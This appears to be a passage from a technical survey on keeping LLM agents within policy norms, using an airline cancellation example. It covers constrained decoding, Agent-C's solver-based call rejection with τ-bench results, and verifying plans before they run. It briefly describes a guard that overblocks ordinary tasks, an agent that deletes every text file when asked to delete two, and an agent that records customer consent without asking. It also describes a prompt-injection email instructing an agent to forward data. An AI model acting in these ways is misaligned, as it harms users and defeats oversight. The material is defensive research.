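Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. Without a constraint, the model wrote one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Once the model had started with 0, the grammar allowed only 00000.

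### Remedies and what they cost

Rejection sampling is exact but needs 1/Z plans on average, where Z is the model's compliance rate. That is 5.3 plans in the example, 1.4 for a model that complies 70% of the time, and 100 for one that complies 1% of the time. At 70%, anything more elaborate is probably not worth building.

Park and colleagues' ASAp algorithm estimates h from its own samples. It starts by treating h as 1 for every partial plan that can still comply, as masking does. After each sample, it works backwards along the path and subtracts the probability that the mask removed. If the first plan starts with A, the estimate for A drops from 1 to 0.01, and the chance that the next plan starts with A is 0.008/0.208, or 3.8%. Once a later plan starts with B, the estimate for B drops to 0.9 and the chances of starting with A or B are exact.

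ASAp takes far longer to converge with real models. Park and colleagues ran it with Mistral-7B for 2,000 samples on each of 36 problems, and on some of them the output distribution barely moved closer to the target. Compared with masking, ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often on one family of problems and 73% less often on another, where it had converged more slowly. Its first sample is the same as under plain masking, and its estimates apply to only one prompt, so an agent that writes a single plan per customer gains nothing from it.

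Beam search is simpler. With a beam of two, the decoder keeps both A and B after the first step. After the second, no partial plan starting with A has a probability above 0.008, while B followed by `cancel` has 0.2, so B ranks first. This works only if the decoder ranks partial plans by the model's original probabilities, because with the rescaled probabilities A would keep its 0.8. The decoder can also drop B too early if the violations after A come several steps later. Beam search also looks for the most probable plans rather than sampling plans in the right proportions.

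Sequential Monte Carlo also keeps several partial plans, called particles, but corrects their proportions. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the probability that the mask left standing.
3. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones disappear.

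With ten particles in the cancellation example, typically about eight start with A and two with B. Each A particle ends with weight 0.01 and each B particle with 0.9, so A's share is 0.08/1.88, again 4.3%. But in 11% of runs all ten particles start with A, so there is no B plan to choose. If the third step is skipped and a plan is drawn by weight, it starts with A in 15% of all runs with ten particles and about 5% with fifty.

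Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The closest to planning is *goal inference*, in which Llama 3.1 8B reads a description of a block-stacking problem and a plan that solves it, then writes the goal in a formal planning language. A grammar mask raised accuracy from 6.3% to 8.6%, and correcting the weights made no significant difference (8.3%). The full method, which also simulates the plan to test whether the goal written so far matches the final state, reached 41.9%. The correction had its clearest effect on database queries, where it raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7%. So the distortion was real but small on these tasks, and the additional check mattered more on goal inference. The check rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, on top of the time needed to run the model for every particle.

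Another approach is to estimate h in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues let the model write 1,000 outputs per grammar without a mask, then train a small classifier to predict from the candidate token and the parser's current state whether an output will be valid. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. With Mistral-7B, a logistic regression classifier came closer to the target distribution than masking did on 12 of 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed. Özgü and colleagues measured closeness to the model's distribution, not the quality of the outputs.

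For norms, the automaton's state could replace the parser state. An operator would log a few thousand plans generated without masking and record how often the model goes on to comply from each of the states "unchecked", "checked" and "confirmation owed". This would be enough to distinguish A from B, since A leaves the automaton in "unchecked" and B moves it to "checked". It would miss any difference between two partial plans that leave the automaton in the same state.

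*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) combines the constraint's automaton with a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model that lets a program calculate future probabilities exactly. The combination steers the particles in sequential Monte Carlo, so the method needs far fewer of them, and the output satisfies the constraint within any given token budget. The drawback is that the method needs this second model, which can only approximate the language model.

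Another option is to change the planner itself. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the mask during reinforcement learning and rewards complete outputs, so that training can move probability away from starts that lead to bad outputs under the mask. This requires access to the weights and a way to score whole plans. Stating the norms in the prompt is much easier. If doing so raised the chance of complying after A from 0.01 to 0.5, the correct share of A would be 69%, and the error in masking's 80% would be tolerable.

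### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Requirements in the prompt and a mask that leaves no room for reasoning may each make a model's output worse. Nearly all the experiments on this concern output formats such as JSON.

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on arithmetic word problems, symbolic puzzles and classification. On the word problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 76% in plain text and 49% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. LLaMA-3-8B fell from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. The order of the fields caused part of the decline. In one puzzle, every GPT-3.5-turbo response in JSON mode gave the answer before the reasons, so the model couldn't work through the problem first. Most models lost almost no accuracy when they answered in plain text and then converted the answer to the required format.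 The restricted format improved results on some classification tasks.

These models are long out of date, and in the same study the newer GPT-4o-mini lost only 3 points on the word problems under an enforced schema. The effect of field order has held up better, and later work gives a theoretical reason for it.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems if the grammar allows only a finite set of final answers. Under standard assumptions, such a model cannot decide in general whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, but a suitable model can if it is allowed to write intermediate steps before the answer. Their decoder therefore applies the mask only from when the model writes an opening marker until it writes the closing one.

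They tested nine open models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems whose answers are formulas. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Reasoning, no mask | Reasoning, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

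The first two columns are almost the same, so the mask itself did little harm. Most of the loss came from the missing reasoning. Across all nine models, reasoning first and masking afterwards scored 3 to 18 points higher than masking alone. It also scored 2 to 10 points higher than unmasked reasoning, because fewer formulas were malformed. On FOLIO, where three models translated English arguments into logic, the ordinary mask, whose grammar allowed reasoning in comments, already did better than unmasked reasoning.

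In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks in four formats. On the three reasoning tasks, asking for a format lowered the accuracy of the six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Better sampling can recover at most those 1.6 points.

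Two remedies recovered most of the loss. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average and lowered it significantly in only 2 of 72 comparisons, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think before its formatted answer raised accuracy by 9.2 points, but lowered it in 11 comparisons and didn't help with writing.

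Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when masking enforced an XML grammar, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell from 89% to about 30% because it filled the answer field with placeholder text. It did not have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON.

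Other work from 2026 is divided on the effect of format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, and another study in which strict schemas lowered scores by up to 8.7 points. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, producing the schema is a substantial part of the work, so the model can give a wrong answer in a valid format.

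### From formats to norms

The distortion argument applies to a plan under N1 and N2 because it holds for any constraint that a program can check from left to right. The accuracy figures don't apply, because a format is supposed to leave the content of an answer unchanged, whereas a norm changes what the agent may do. Lee and colleagues also warn against extending their results to constraints that encode correctness.

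A norm can also help the planner. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint that fits the target helps a small model more than a large one. N1 fits a cancellation because a good plan includes the check anyway. It fits badly if the passenger has already flown and still wants the booking cancelled, because then no compliant plan can do what the passenger asked.

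Letting the model reason before it writes the plan probably works here too, and the guarantee still holds as long as the runtime executes only the part generated under the mask. But the norms should be available to the model while it reasons. Otherwise its reasoning may lead to a plan that looks up the booking and cancels it at once, and the model will then start the plan with almost all the probability on steps that the mask removes.

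There is little direct evidence of how masking changes plans. In the drone experiments by Wu and colleagues, safe plans took somewhat longer to carry out with masking. Distortion could be the cause, or safe routes may be longer. Comparing masked plans with unmasked ones cannot settle this, because it mixes the benefit of removing violations with any harm from distortion. A cleaner test would compare masked plans with rejection-sampled plans from the same model and prompt. Both sets comply, so any difference in how often they complete the task comes from distortion. In the cancellation example, where only plans starting with B cancel the booking, 20% of the masked plans would do what the customer asked, compared with 96% of the rejection-sampled plans.

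## Rejecting and regenerating a tool call as it is written

An agent that acts one call at a time can apply rejection sampling to each call. The model writes the call, a program tests it, and the decoder discards the call if it breaks a norm. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, works this way and falls between token masking and runtime enforcement.

### Norms as queries to a solver

Agent-C has its own specification language with five predicates. `Forall` and `Exists` concern one tool: every call to it must meet a condition, or at least one call must. `Before` and `After` require an earlier or later call to a second tool whenever the agent calls the first. `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order. Conditions can compare arguments, refer to the result of an earlier call with `output`, and query the database with `state`, which runs one of the projection functions described earlier.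 With simplified tool names, the three norms become:

- **N1:** `Before(cancel(id=r), True, f:check_flown(id=s), r==s && output(f)=="no flight flown")`
- **N2:** `After(cancel(id=r), True, confirm(id=s), r==s)`
- **N3:** `Before(refund(id=r, method=m), True, look_up(id=s), r==s && state(paid_with(r,m))==true)`

The condition `r==s` matches each check to the right reservation, so one set of rules covers every booking. N3 follows the pattern of the rules for τ-bench, which attach the database condition to a required earlier call, so it also requires a lookup before the refund. A good agent would make that lookup anyway.

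In this language, only `Before` can refer to the result of a call, so N2 requires a confirmation even if the cancellation failed with an error. Chains of rules can also be stricter than intended. If an operator wants a lookup, then a flown-status check, then the cancellation, and writes one `Before` rule for each pair, the rules forbid a flown-status check without an earlier lookup even in sessions where nobody cancels anything.

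Agent-C translates the norms into first-order logic and passes them to Z3, an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*. An SMT solver determines whether any values make a formula about numbers, strings and other data true. The formula combines the norms with the calls made so far and the proposed call, and leaves all later calls open. A solution is a compliant way to continue the session. If there is none, the proposed call would lead to a dead state.

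*VIGIL* (2026), another monitor built on an SMT solver, uses the fact that a safety norm over a finite recorded trace unfolds into a quantifier-free formula. For N1, "some earlier call was a clear check" becomes "call 1 was a clear check, or call 2 was", and so on. Agent-C's queries are harder because they also range over calls that haven't happened yet, and no procedure can decide every formula of this kind. Kamath and colleagues limit each query to two minutes. The algorithm accepts a call only if the solver reports a solution, so a timeout cannot let a violation through, but it can block a compliant call.

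### One call, step by step

For a model whose token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C produces a call as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C treats this as an attempt to end the session.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, the decoder discards that argument and the model writes another.
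3. Once all required arguments are there, Agent-C runs the projection functions for this tool and records the current state.
4. It appends the call and the state to the trace and queries the solver.
5. If there is a solution, the call runs. Otherwise the decoder discards everything back to the start of the tool's name, and the process begins again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Going back like this is called *backtracking*, a technique Agent-C takes from *IterGen* (2024). IterGen's parser records where each grammatical unit occurs in the output, so the decoder can return to the start of the latest argument or name. The decoder keeps the text before that point, and the model doesn't have to process its prompt again.

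Suppose the agent has looked up reservation RES123 and the model writes a cancellation with that number. The argument has the right type, and N1 needs no projection function. N1 requires an earlier check showing that no flight has been flown, but the only earlier call is the lookup, and no later call can change that. The formula therefore has no solution, and the decoder discards the call. If the model next writes `check_flown`, the solver finds a solution and the tool runs. Once the tool returns "no flight flown", the same cancellation passes. It also passes under N2, because the solver can place a confirmation at a later position.

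The model then writes a call to refund the customer to a PayPal account. Agent-C runs `paid_with` on the booking record, which returns false because the customer paid by credit card, so again there is no solution. The decoder discards the whole call even though only the payment method is wrong, because it checks individual arguments for type but not against the norms.

### How this differs from a mask

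The solver runs only when the call is complete, so the model can write a forbidden call in full. Agent-C therefore enforces norms by rejecting the call and backtracking, not by masking tokens. Running one query per call also takes far less time than running one per token, which matters when a query can take seconds or longer.

Backtracking avoids the problem with tool names that share a prefix. When Agent-C rejects `cancel_reservation`, it removes the whole name, so the model can still choose the flown-status check and isn't forced into `cancel_seat_request`. Masking works better for N3 because it can allow only the right identifier. With backtracking, `paid_with` only returns yes or no, so each rejection rules out just one payment method.

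If the model samples its calls independently, rejecting whole calls also preserves the relative probabilities of the compliant ones. The distortion described in the previous section remains from one call to the next, because the solver, like a mask, tests only whether a compliant continuation exists. In practice, it is doubtful that the relative probabilities are preserved even within a single call. Kamath and colleagues ran their open models at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and would write the rejected call again. Agent-C therefore adds penalties that make repetition less likely, which also change the relative probabilities.

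### Models behind a commercial interface

Agent-C has a second algorithm, *reprompting*, for rented models, whose token probabilities it cannot access and whose output it cannot rewind. It sends the full prompt, waits for the response, extracts the tool call, and applies the same type check, state query and solver query. If the call fails a check, Agent-C discards the response and sends the prompt again.

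Reprompting in effect checks each finished action. It blocks the same calls as a runtime monitor with the same formulas and database queries would, and differs only in requesting a replacement before the rejected call reaches the rest of the agent's software. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 all come from reprompting, so they are evidence more about runtime enforcement than about constrained generation.

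Kamath and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Token counts are averages per call to the model.

| | Retail: backtracking | Retail: reprompting | Airline: backtracking | Airline: reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

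Both versions had 100% conformance. Reprompting rejected far more tokens, probably because it discards the whole response, including any reasoning before the call, while backtracking removes only the call.

### Running out of attempts and stopping too early

If the model fails to write a compliant call within the allowed attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to `emit_error`, a dummy tool that changes nothing in the database. The tool returns a message listing possible reasons for the failure, which becomes part of the next prompt. No norm mentions this tool, so the trace still complies and the session continues. The message may help the model correct itself, but it doesn't provide a compliant way to reach the customer's goal. He et al. similarly object that runtime monitors in general, including Agent-C, leave the agent with no verified plan for recovering after a block.

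When the model writes text instead of a call, Agent-C appends an end event to the trace, which rules out later tool calls, and queries the solver again. If the agent has cancelled RES123 without sending a confirmation, the solver finds no solution, because the confirmation can no longer follow. Agent-C then drops the text and ends the session with an error. The algorithm has no step that reminds the model of the missing confirmation and lets it continue. The reservation is therefore cancelled and the customer has no confirmation, which violates N2.

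The same can happen when N2 conflicts with a ban on messaging customers who have opted out, if the ban refers to the database. When the agent proposes the cancellation, the solver leaves the database state at later calls open. It can therefore find a solution in which the customer has opted back in by then, and the cancellation passes. Agent-C then blocks the confirmation, and the session can only end in an error.

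### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and ran their experiments three times. They compared it with an agent that had no guard, with AgentSpec, a rule-based runtime monitor, and with DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter language model that checks each call against a policy written in English. They didn't test AgentSpec or DynaGuard on the closed models.

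| Model | Guard | Retail: conformance | Retail: safe success | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 23.5% | 11.3% | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| | DynaGuard | 69.2% | 7.2% | 65.8% | 16.8% |
| | AgentSpec | 85.8% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 42.1% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
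| | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

Agent-C had the highest safe success everywhere except on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec scored about three points higher. DynaGuard often blocked violations but also rejected so many calls that the agent finished fewer retail tasks than it did with no guard.

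In a further 17 tasks in each domain, a simulated customer wanted something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the policy in 24% of the retail tasks and carried out the harmful request in 29%. Agent-C reduced the harmful outcomes to zero for every model. In one of these tasks, the customer asks to return a laptop from someone else's order. With AgentSpec as the guard, Qwen3-14B identified the customer correctly but then tried to open the order without checking whose it was. Agent-C's rule looks up the order's owner in the database. According to Kamath and colleagues, monitors like AgentSpec cannot express conditions on the tools' state, so part of Agent-C's lead comes from what its rule language can express and not from when it checks.

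Their abstract reports that conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. It also reports that utility, their term for safe success, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The starting conformance values are averages over all 199 tasks, including the 34 adversarial ones. On ordinary tasks alone, both models started at about 86%. The utility figures are less certain. The abstract of the conference version by Kamath and colleagues gives 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, which matches the table's results averaged over the 165 ordinary tasks. These figures are safer to use, and they put the gain at about three points for each model.

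With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 494 with DynaGuard, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard. The relative slowdown was greater for small models. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, Agent-C took 331 seconds and the unguarded agent took 149.

Kamath and colleagues don't report how much of this time the solver used. Agent-C added roughly 90 to 180 seconds per task regardless of model size. It produced slightly fewer output tokens per model call than the unguarded agent, so the extra time probably doesn't come from longer responses. It could come from the solver and the database queries, or from sessions that lasted for more calls because the agent got further.

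### Why conformance is 100%

Perfect conformance follows from the design, because only calls that the solver has approved can run, and a session can end normally only if the solver approves the ending. Kamath and colleagues prove by induction over the steps of the agent loop that every session that ends normally complies. The theorem does not cover sessions that end in the error state. The benchmark's policies consist almost entirely of conditions that must hold before a call, like N1 and N3, so the experiments hardly tested duties like N2.

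The proof assumes that the projection functions are correct and that no other process changes the database between the check and the call. If an airline employee edits the booking in between, the answer from `paid_with` may be out of date when the refund runs.

Conformance is also measured against the formulas, which can differ from the policy. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to the database, but the customer gives consent in conversation, which the solver cannot access. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed, and the formula requires this call. An agent that calls the tool without asking the customer satisfies the formula but breaks the policy. An unguarded agent that obtains consent but does not record it may count as non-compliant, which would make the unguarded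 models look worse than they are. The harm scores are a more independent test because they depend on hand-written lists of malicious actions.

### Why safe success rose

Safe success went up with the guard, even though one would expect blocking calls to prevent some tasks from being completed. This is partly because of how safe success is measured. If an unguarded agent reaches the right outcome but skips a required check, the task counts as a failure. If Agent-C makes it run the check first and the rest of the session stays the same, the task counts as a success, although the agent has completed no more tasks than before. On ordinary tasks, Claude and GPT-5 each violated a norm about 14% of the time without a guard. Turning fewer than a quarter of those sessions into compliant successes would account for the whole gain. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many tasks were completed regardless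 of violations, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from sessions like these.

Another part comes from the benchmark. τ-bench compares final databases, so an agent can pass by changing nothing whenever the correct response is to refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. With Agent-C, the three Qwen3 models scored between 35% and 39% on the airline tasks. Their improvement on these tasks, from 12% to 39% for Qwen3-8B, could come entirely from blocking changes that should not have been made. This cannot explain their retail scores of 42% to 53%, which are far above the 6% for an agent that does nothing.

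In retail, the guard probably helped the small models finish their work. The norm encodes a step of the correct procedure, so a rejection also serves as a hint about the missing step. Kamath and colleagues describe a session in which a customer wants to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B tried to open the order before identifying the customer, and Agent-C rejected the call. In the next round, the model looked the customer up by name and postcode and then completed the exchange.

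Backtracking contributed less than the check itself. For Qwen3-8B, safe success on retail tasks was 11.3% without a guard, 36.5% with reprompting and 42.1% with backtracking. Some of the first increase may be unrelated to norms, because Agent-C also checks that each call is complete and has arguments of the right type. Small models often get these wrong, and the evaluation did not include an agent with only these checks.

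Guards don't always raise the rate of safe success. On the retail tasks of the newer τ²-Bench, He and colleagues measured a safe success rate of 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard and 37.7% with AgentSpec.

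## Verifying the finished plan before execution

Checking calls one at a time can leave a task half done. Agent-C detects a missing confirmation only when the agent tries to end the session, after the reservation is gone. If the agent writes its whole plan first, a verifier can detect the missing confirmation while the reservation is still intact.

Systems that work this way follow roughly the same procedure:

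1. The model writes a plan, with branches for the different results its tools may return.
2. A program or a language model translates the plan into a formal model, unless the plan is already in a formal language.
3. A checker examines every path through the formal model against the norms.
4. If some path violates a norm, the checker outputs that path as a *counterexample*.
5. The model revises the plan and the checker starts again, until a plan passes or the retry budget runs out.

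If the budget runs out, the safe default is to run nothing and pass the request to a human.

### The plan as a graph of states

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) represents a plan as a *Kripke structure*, the usual input to a model checker. A Kripke structure is a tuple K = (S, S₀, R, L), where S is a finite set of states, S₀ is the set of states in which a run can begin, R is the set of allowed transitions from one state to the next, and L labels each state with the propositions true in it.

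For the airline agent, a state can represent the moment just after a call and carry a label such as *cancel* or *clear*. If a tool can return two results, the state before the call has two successors. Each path from a starting state to an end is one trace that the plan could produce.

To check N1 and N2, the checker runs the plan alongside the four-state automaton from the first section. It begins with the pair (start of plan, "unchecked"), follows every transition in the plan, and updates the automaton with the labels of each new state. A pair is a violation if the automaton is in "dead", or if the plan ends there and the automaton doesn't accept. The checker visits each pair at most once, so a plan with 30 states needs at most 120 visits, even if its branches split and rejoin often enough to create thousands of paths. It also records how it reached each pair so it can reconstruct the path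 to a violation.

### Two faulty cancellation plans

Suppose the airline also refuses to cancel bookings that are more than 24 hours old. Plan A, adapted from an example by He and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Look up RES123 and note when the customer booked it.
2. Compute the number of hours since then.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel, send the confirmation and end.
4. Otherwise, tell the customer that the airline can't cancel the booking, and end.

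Plan B leaves out the 24-hour rule to keep the example short, but includes the flown-status check and a refund:

1. Look up RES123.
2. Run the flown-status check. If the passenger has flown any flight, refuse and end.
3. Cancel.
4. Refund the payment method found in step 1.
5. If the refund succeeds, send the confirmation and end.
6. If the refund tool returns an error, transfer the customer to a human and end.

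The checker finds one bad path in each plan:

| Plan | Step | Result on this path | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look up | Booking found | Unchecked |
| | Compute hours | 5 | Unchecked |
| | Cancel | Cancelled | Dead |
| B | Look up | Booking found | Unchecked |
| | Flown-status check | No flight flown | Checked |
| | Cancel | Cancelled | Confirmation owed |
| | Refund | Error | Confirmation owed |
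| | Transfer to human | Transferred | Confirmation owed |
| | End | | Not allowed to end here |

Few passengers fly within a day of booking, so the fault in plan A would rarely matter. But somebody who books in the morning and flies at noon could still cancel that flight in the evening. The fault in plan B is also easy to miss in testing, because a trial run with a working refund tool ends with a confirmation. The checker finds this fault because it tries every result the formal model allows.

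Plan A needs two small repairs: the flown-status check before the cancellation, and a branch that refuses to cancel if the result is bad. Plan B also needs only a small repair. The confirmation can move to just after the cancellation, so that it no longer depends on the refund. The checker then has to test each revised plan against all the norms again, since fixing one violation can cause another.

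### Proofs from tool contracts

A model checker needs a finite number of states, but the number of hours since a booking can take infinitely many values. One solution is to keep only the distinction the plan uses, between "24 or less" and "more than 24". Another is *deductive verification*, which proves statements about all possible values at once.

This requires a contract for each tool. The contract consists of a precondition P, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition Q, which the tool guarantees afterwards. The verifier goes through the plan and keeps a formula Σ that describes everything known at each point. When the plan takes a branch, the verifier adds the branch's condition g to Σ, and when the plan calls a tool, it adds the tool's postcondition. Before each call, it has to prove

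Σ ∧ g → P.

Suppose the contract for cancelling has the precondition that the passenger has flown no flight in the reservation. When plan A reaches the cancellation, Σ establishes that the record belongs to RES123 and that the hours are correct, and g establishes that they are at most 24. Together these don't imply the precondition, so the proof fails, and the solver can produce a counterexample, such as 5 hours and one flown flight. Suppose the repaired plan calls the flown-status tool, whose contract guarantees that it returns "no flight flown" only when this is true. If the plan cancels only on that branch, the proof succeeds for every booking.

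That precondition is about the world, whereas N1 is about the order of calls. Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, therefore adds a log that exists only in the proof and records each call with its step number, arguments and result. Wherever the plan can end, the verifier must prove that each logged cancellation has an earlier clear check for the same reservation. N2 becomes a similar statement about a later confirmation, and plan B fails it on its error branch. Soteria must also prove that the plan can't get stuck, meaning that at every branching point at least one condition is true.

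Contracts make it possible to verify N3 without knowing the payment method. If the lookup tool's postcondition is that it returns the method used to pay for the booking, and the plan passes this value unchanged to the refund tool, then N3 can be proved for any value. If the tool actually returns the default method from the customer's profile, the proof still succeeds, but the refund can go to the wrong account.

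A contract can also be true but too weak. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent plans a single call that deletes `*.txt`, every text file. This plan is correct if it only has to guarantee that the two files are gone afterwards. The contract also needs a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same, in this case all other files. For the airline, the contract for cancelling should state that the customer's other reservations remain unchanged, and the plan's goal should require this too.

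Some errors in contracts appear once the tools run. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that tests each result against the tool's postcondition before the result can affect the agent's state. This catches a malformed or out-of-range result, but only after the tool has run.

### Advantages over checking single calls

The verifier checks the entire plan, so it can enforce N2 as well as N1 by rejecting any plan that omits the confirmation. It can also reveal a conflict between norms before the agent acts. If N2 conflicts with the ban on messaging customers who have opted out, no plan that cancels the booking can pass.

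A runtime monitor can prevent a violation by stopping a call before it runs. Meijer argues that static verification prevents violations while runtime monitoring detects them after they occur, but that describes monitoring by programs that read logs. His argument about rollbacks is stronger, because a monitor that blocks the fourth call of a session can't undo the first three. When verification rejects a plan, no calls have run yet, so there is nothing to undo.

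Planning first also partly protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. In Meijer's example, a user asks for a summary of her emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. An agent that picks its next call after reading the emails may obey it. If the agent fixed its sequence of calls before opening any email, the instruction can't add a call. Instructions in a tool's description are more dangerous, because the model reads them before it plans. The verifier would still reject the resulting plan if a norm forbade sending the contents of emails to outside addresses.

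Verifying a finished plan assumes that the agent can plan usefully before it knows what its tools will return. Meijer notes that nobody has formally compared how well agents perform with such plans and with direct tool calls. A verified plan can also go out of date, as discussed in a later section.

### Loops and large state spaces

Loops make it harder to cover every path. Suppose plan B retried a failed refund until it succeeded and only then sent the confirmation. If the refund tool never recovered, the plan would retry forever and never send the confirmation. The simplest solution is a limit, such as three attempts, followed by a branch that handles failure.

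Limits also suit *bounded model checking*, one of the methods in NuSMV, the model checker that Ramani and colleagues used. For a path length k, the checker builds a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some path of that length violates the norm:

initial state ∧ k valid transitions ∧ ¬norm.

A solver then looks for a solution, and any it finds is a counterexample. If the plan has no loops and its longest path has 12 steps, checking every length up to 12 covers the whole plan. If a loop can repeat without limit, a search up to a fixed length leaves longer paths unchecked.

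The number of states can also grow quickly. Each yes-or-no fact in the model can double it, so 20 facts allow about a million combinations. According to Dantas and colleagues, model checking on Kripke structures derived from language models' plans becomes intractable as plans get longer and their vocabulary grows. A plan without branches and with a known starting state has only one path, so checking it amounts to simulating it. Checking gets harder when starting conditions are unknown or stored results affect later branches.

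Deductive verification avoids listing the states, but its solver may fail to prove a true statement. A planner can keep each proof small by building its plan from standard procedures, such as a cancellation or a refund, that it has already verified. It then treats each procedure as a single tool with a contract. With eight retries, He and colleagues got 65 of 68 plans through their verifier this way, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner had to write everything out.

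### Who translates the plan

Ramani and colleagues had language models translate plans and their goals into a form that NuSMV could use to check whether each plan was valid. The plans came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems in ordinary language. For each plan, the model declared a true-or-false variable for each fact, set the starting values, and wrote each action as an update that applies only if its preconditions hold. It used a variable called `stage` to keep the actions in order and wrote the goal as F(goal). For comparison, the same models also judged the plans directly.

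| Model | Method | Accuracy | No verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 52.1% | 34.6% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 80.4% | 0% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 95.9% | 6.9% | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 99.6% | 0% | 15.3 |

The times have no unit but are presumably seconds per plan. The accuracy figures leave out plans for which NuSMV returned no verdict, usually because the translation had a syntax error. Counting those plans as errors lowers GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV to about 89%.

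So the formal check was slower and less accurate than asking the language model directly. The weak point was the translation, since NuSMV's verdict applies only to the formal model it receives. Most of GPT-5's errors were the safer kind, in which a valid plan fails. About 7% of valid plans failed, while 99.4% of the plans that passed were valid. More worryingly, some of its translations passed without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do, so a proof about the translation did not guarantee anything about the plan.

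The study had no repair loop and tested only whether plans reached their goals, so it provides little evidence about norms like N1. But it suggests that the planner should write in a formal language from the start, as Soteria's does, or in a fixed format that an ordinary program can convert. Either way, a language model no longer has to translate the plan, though someone or something still has to produce the formulas.

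### VeriPlan and rules confirmed by the user

The rules can come from the user. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio et al., 2025) presents a planning assistant for everyday tasks in which GPT-4 writes the plan and extracts rules from the user's request. It uses templates to help translate each rule into LTL, then translates the rule back into English for the user to confirm or correct. GPT-4 also translates the plan into the language of the model checker PRISM. If the plan breaks any rules, the user and the planner receive a list of them, and the planner tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

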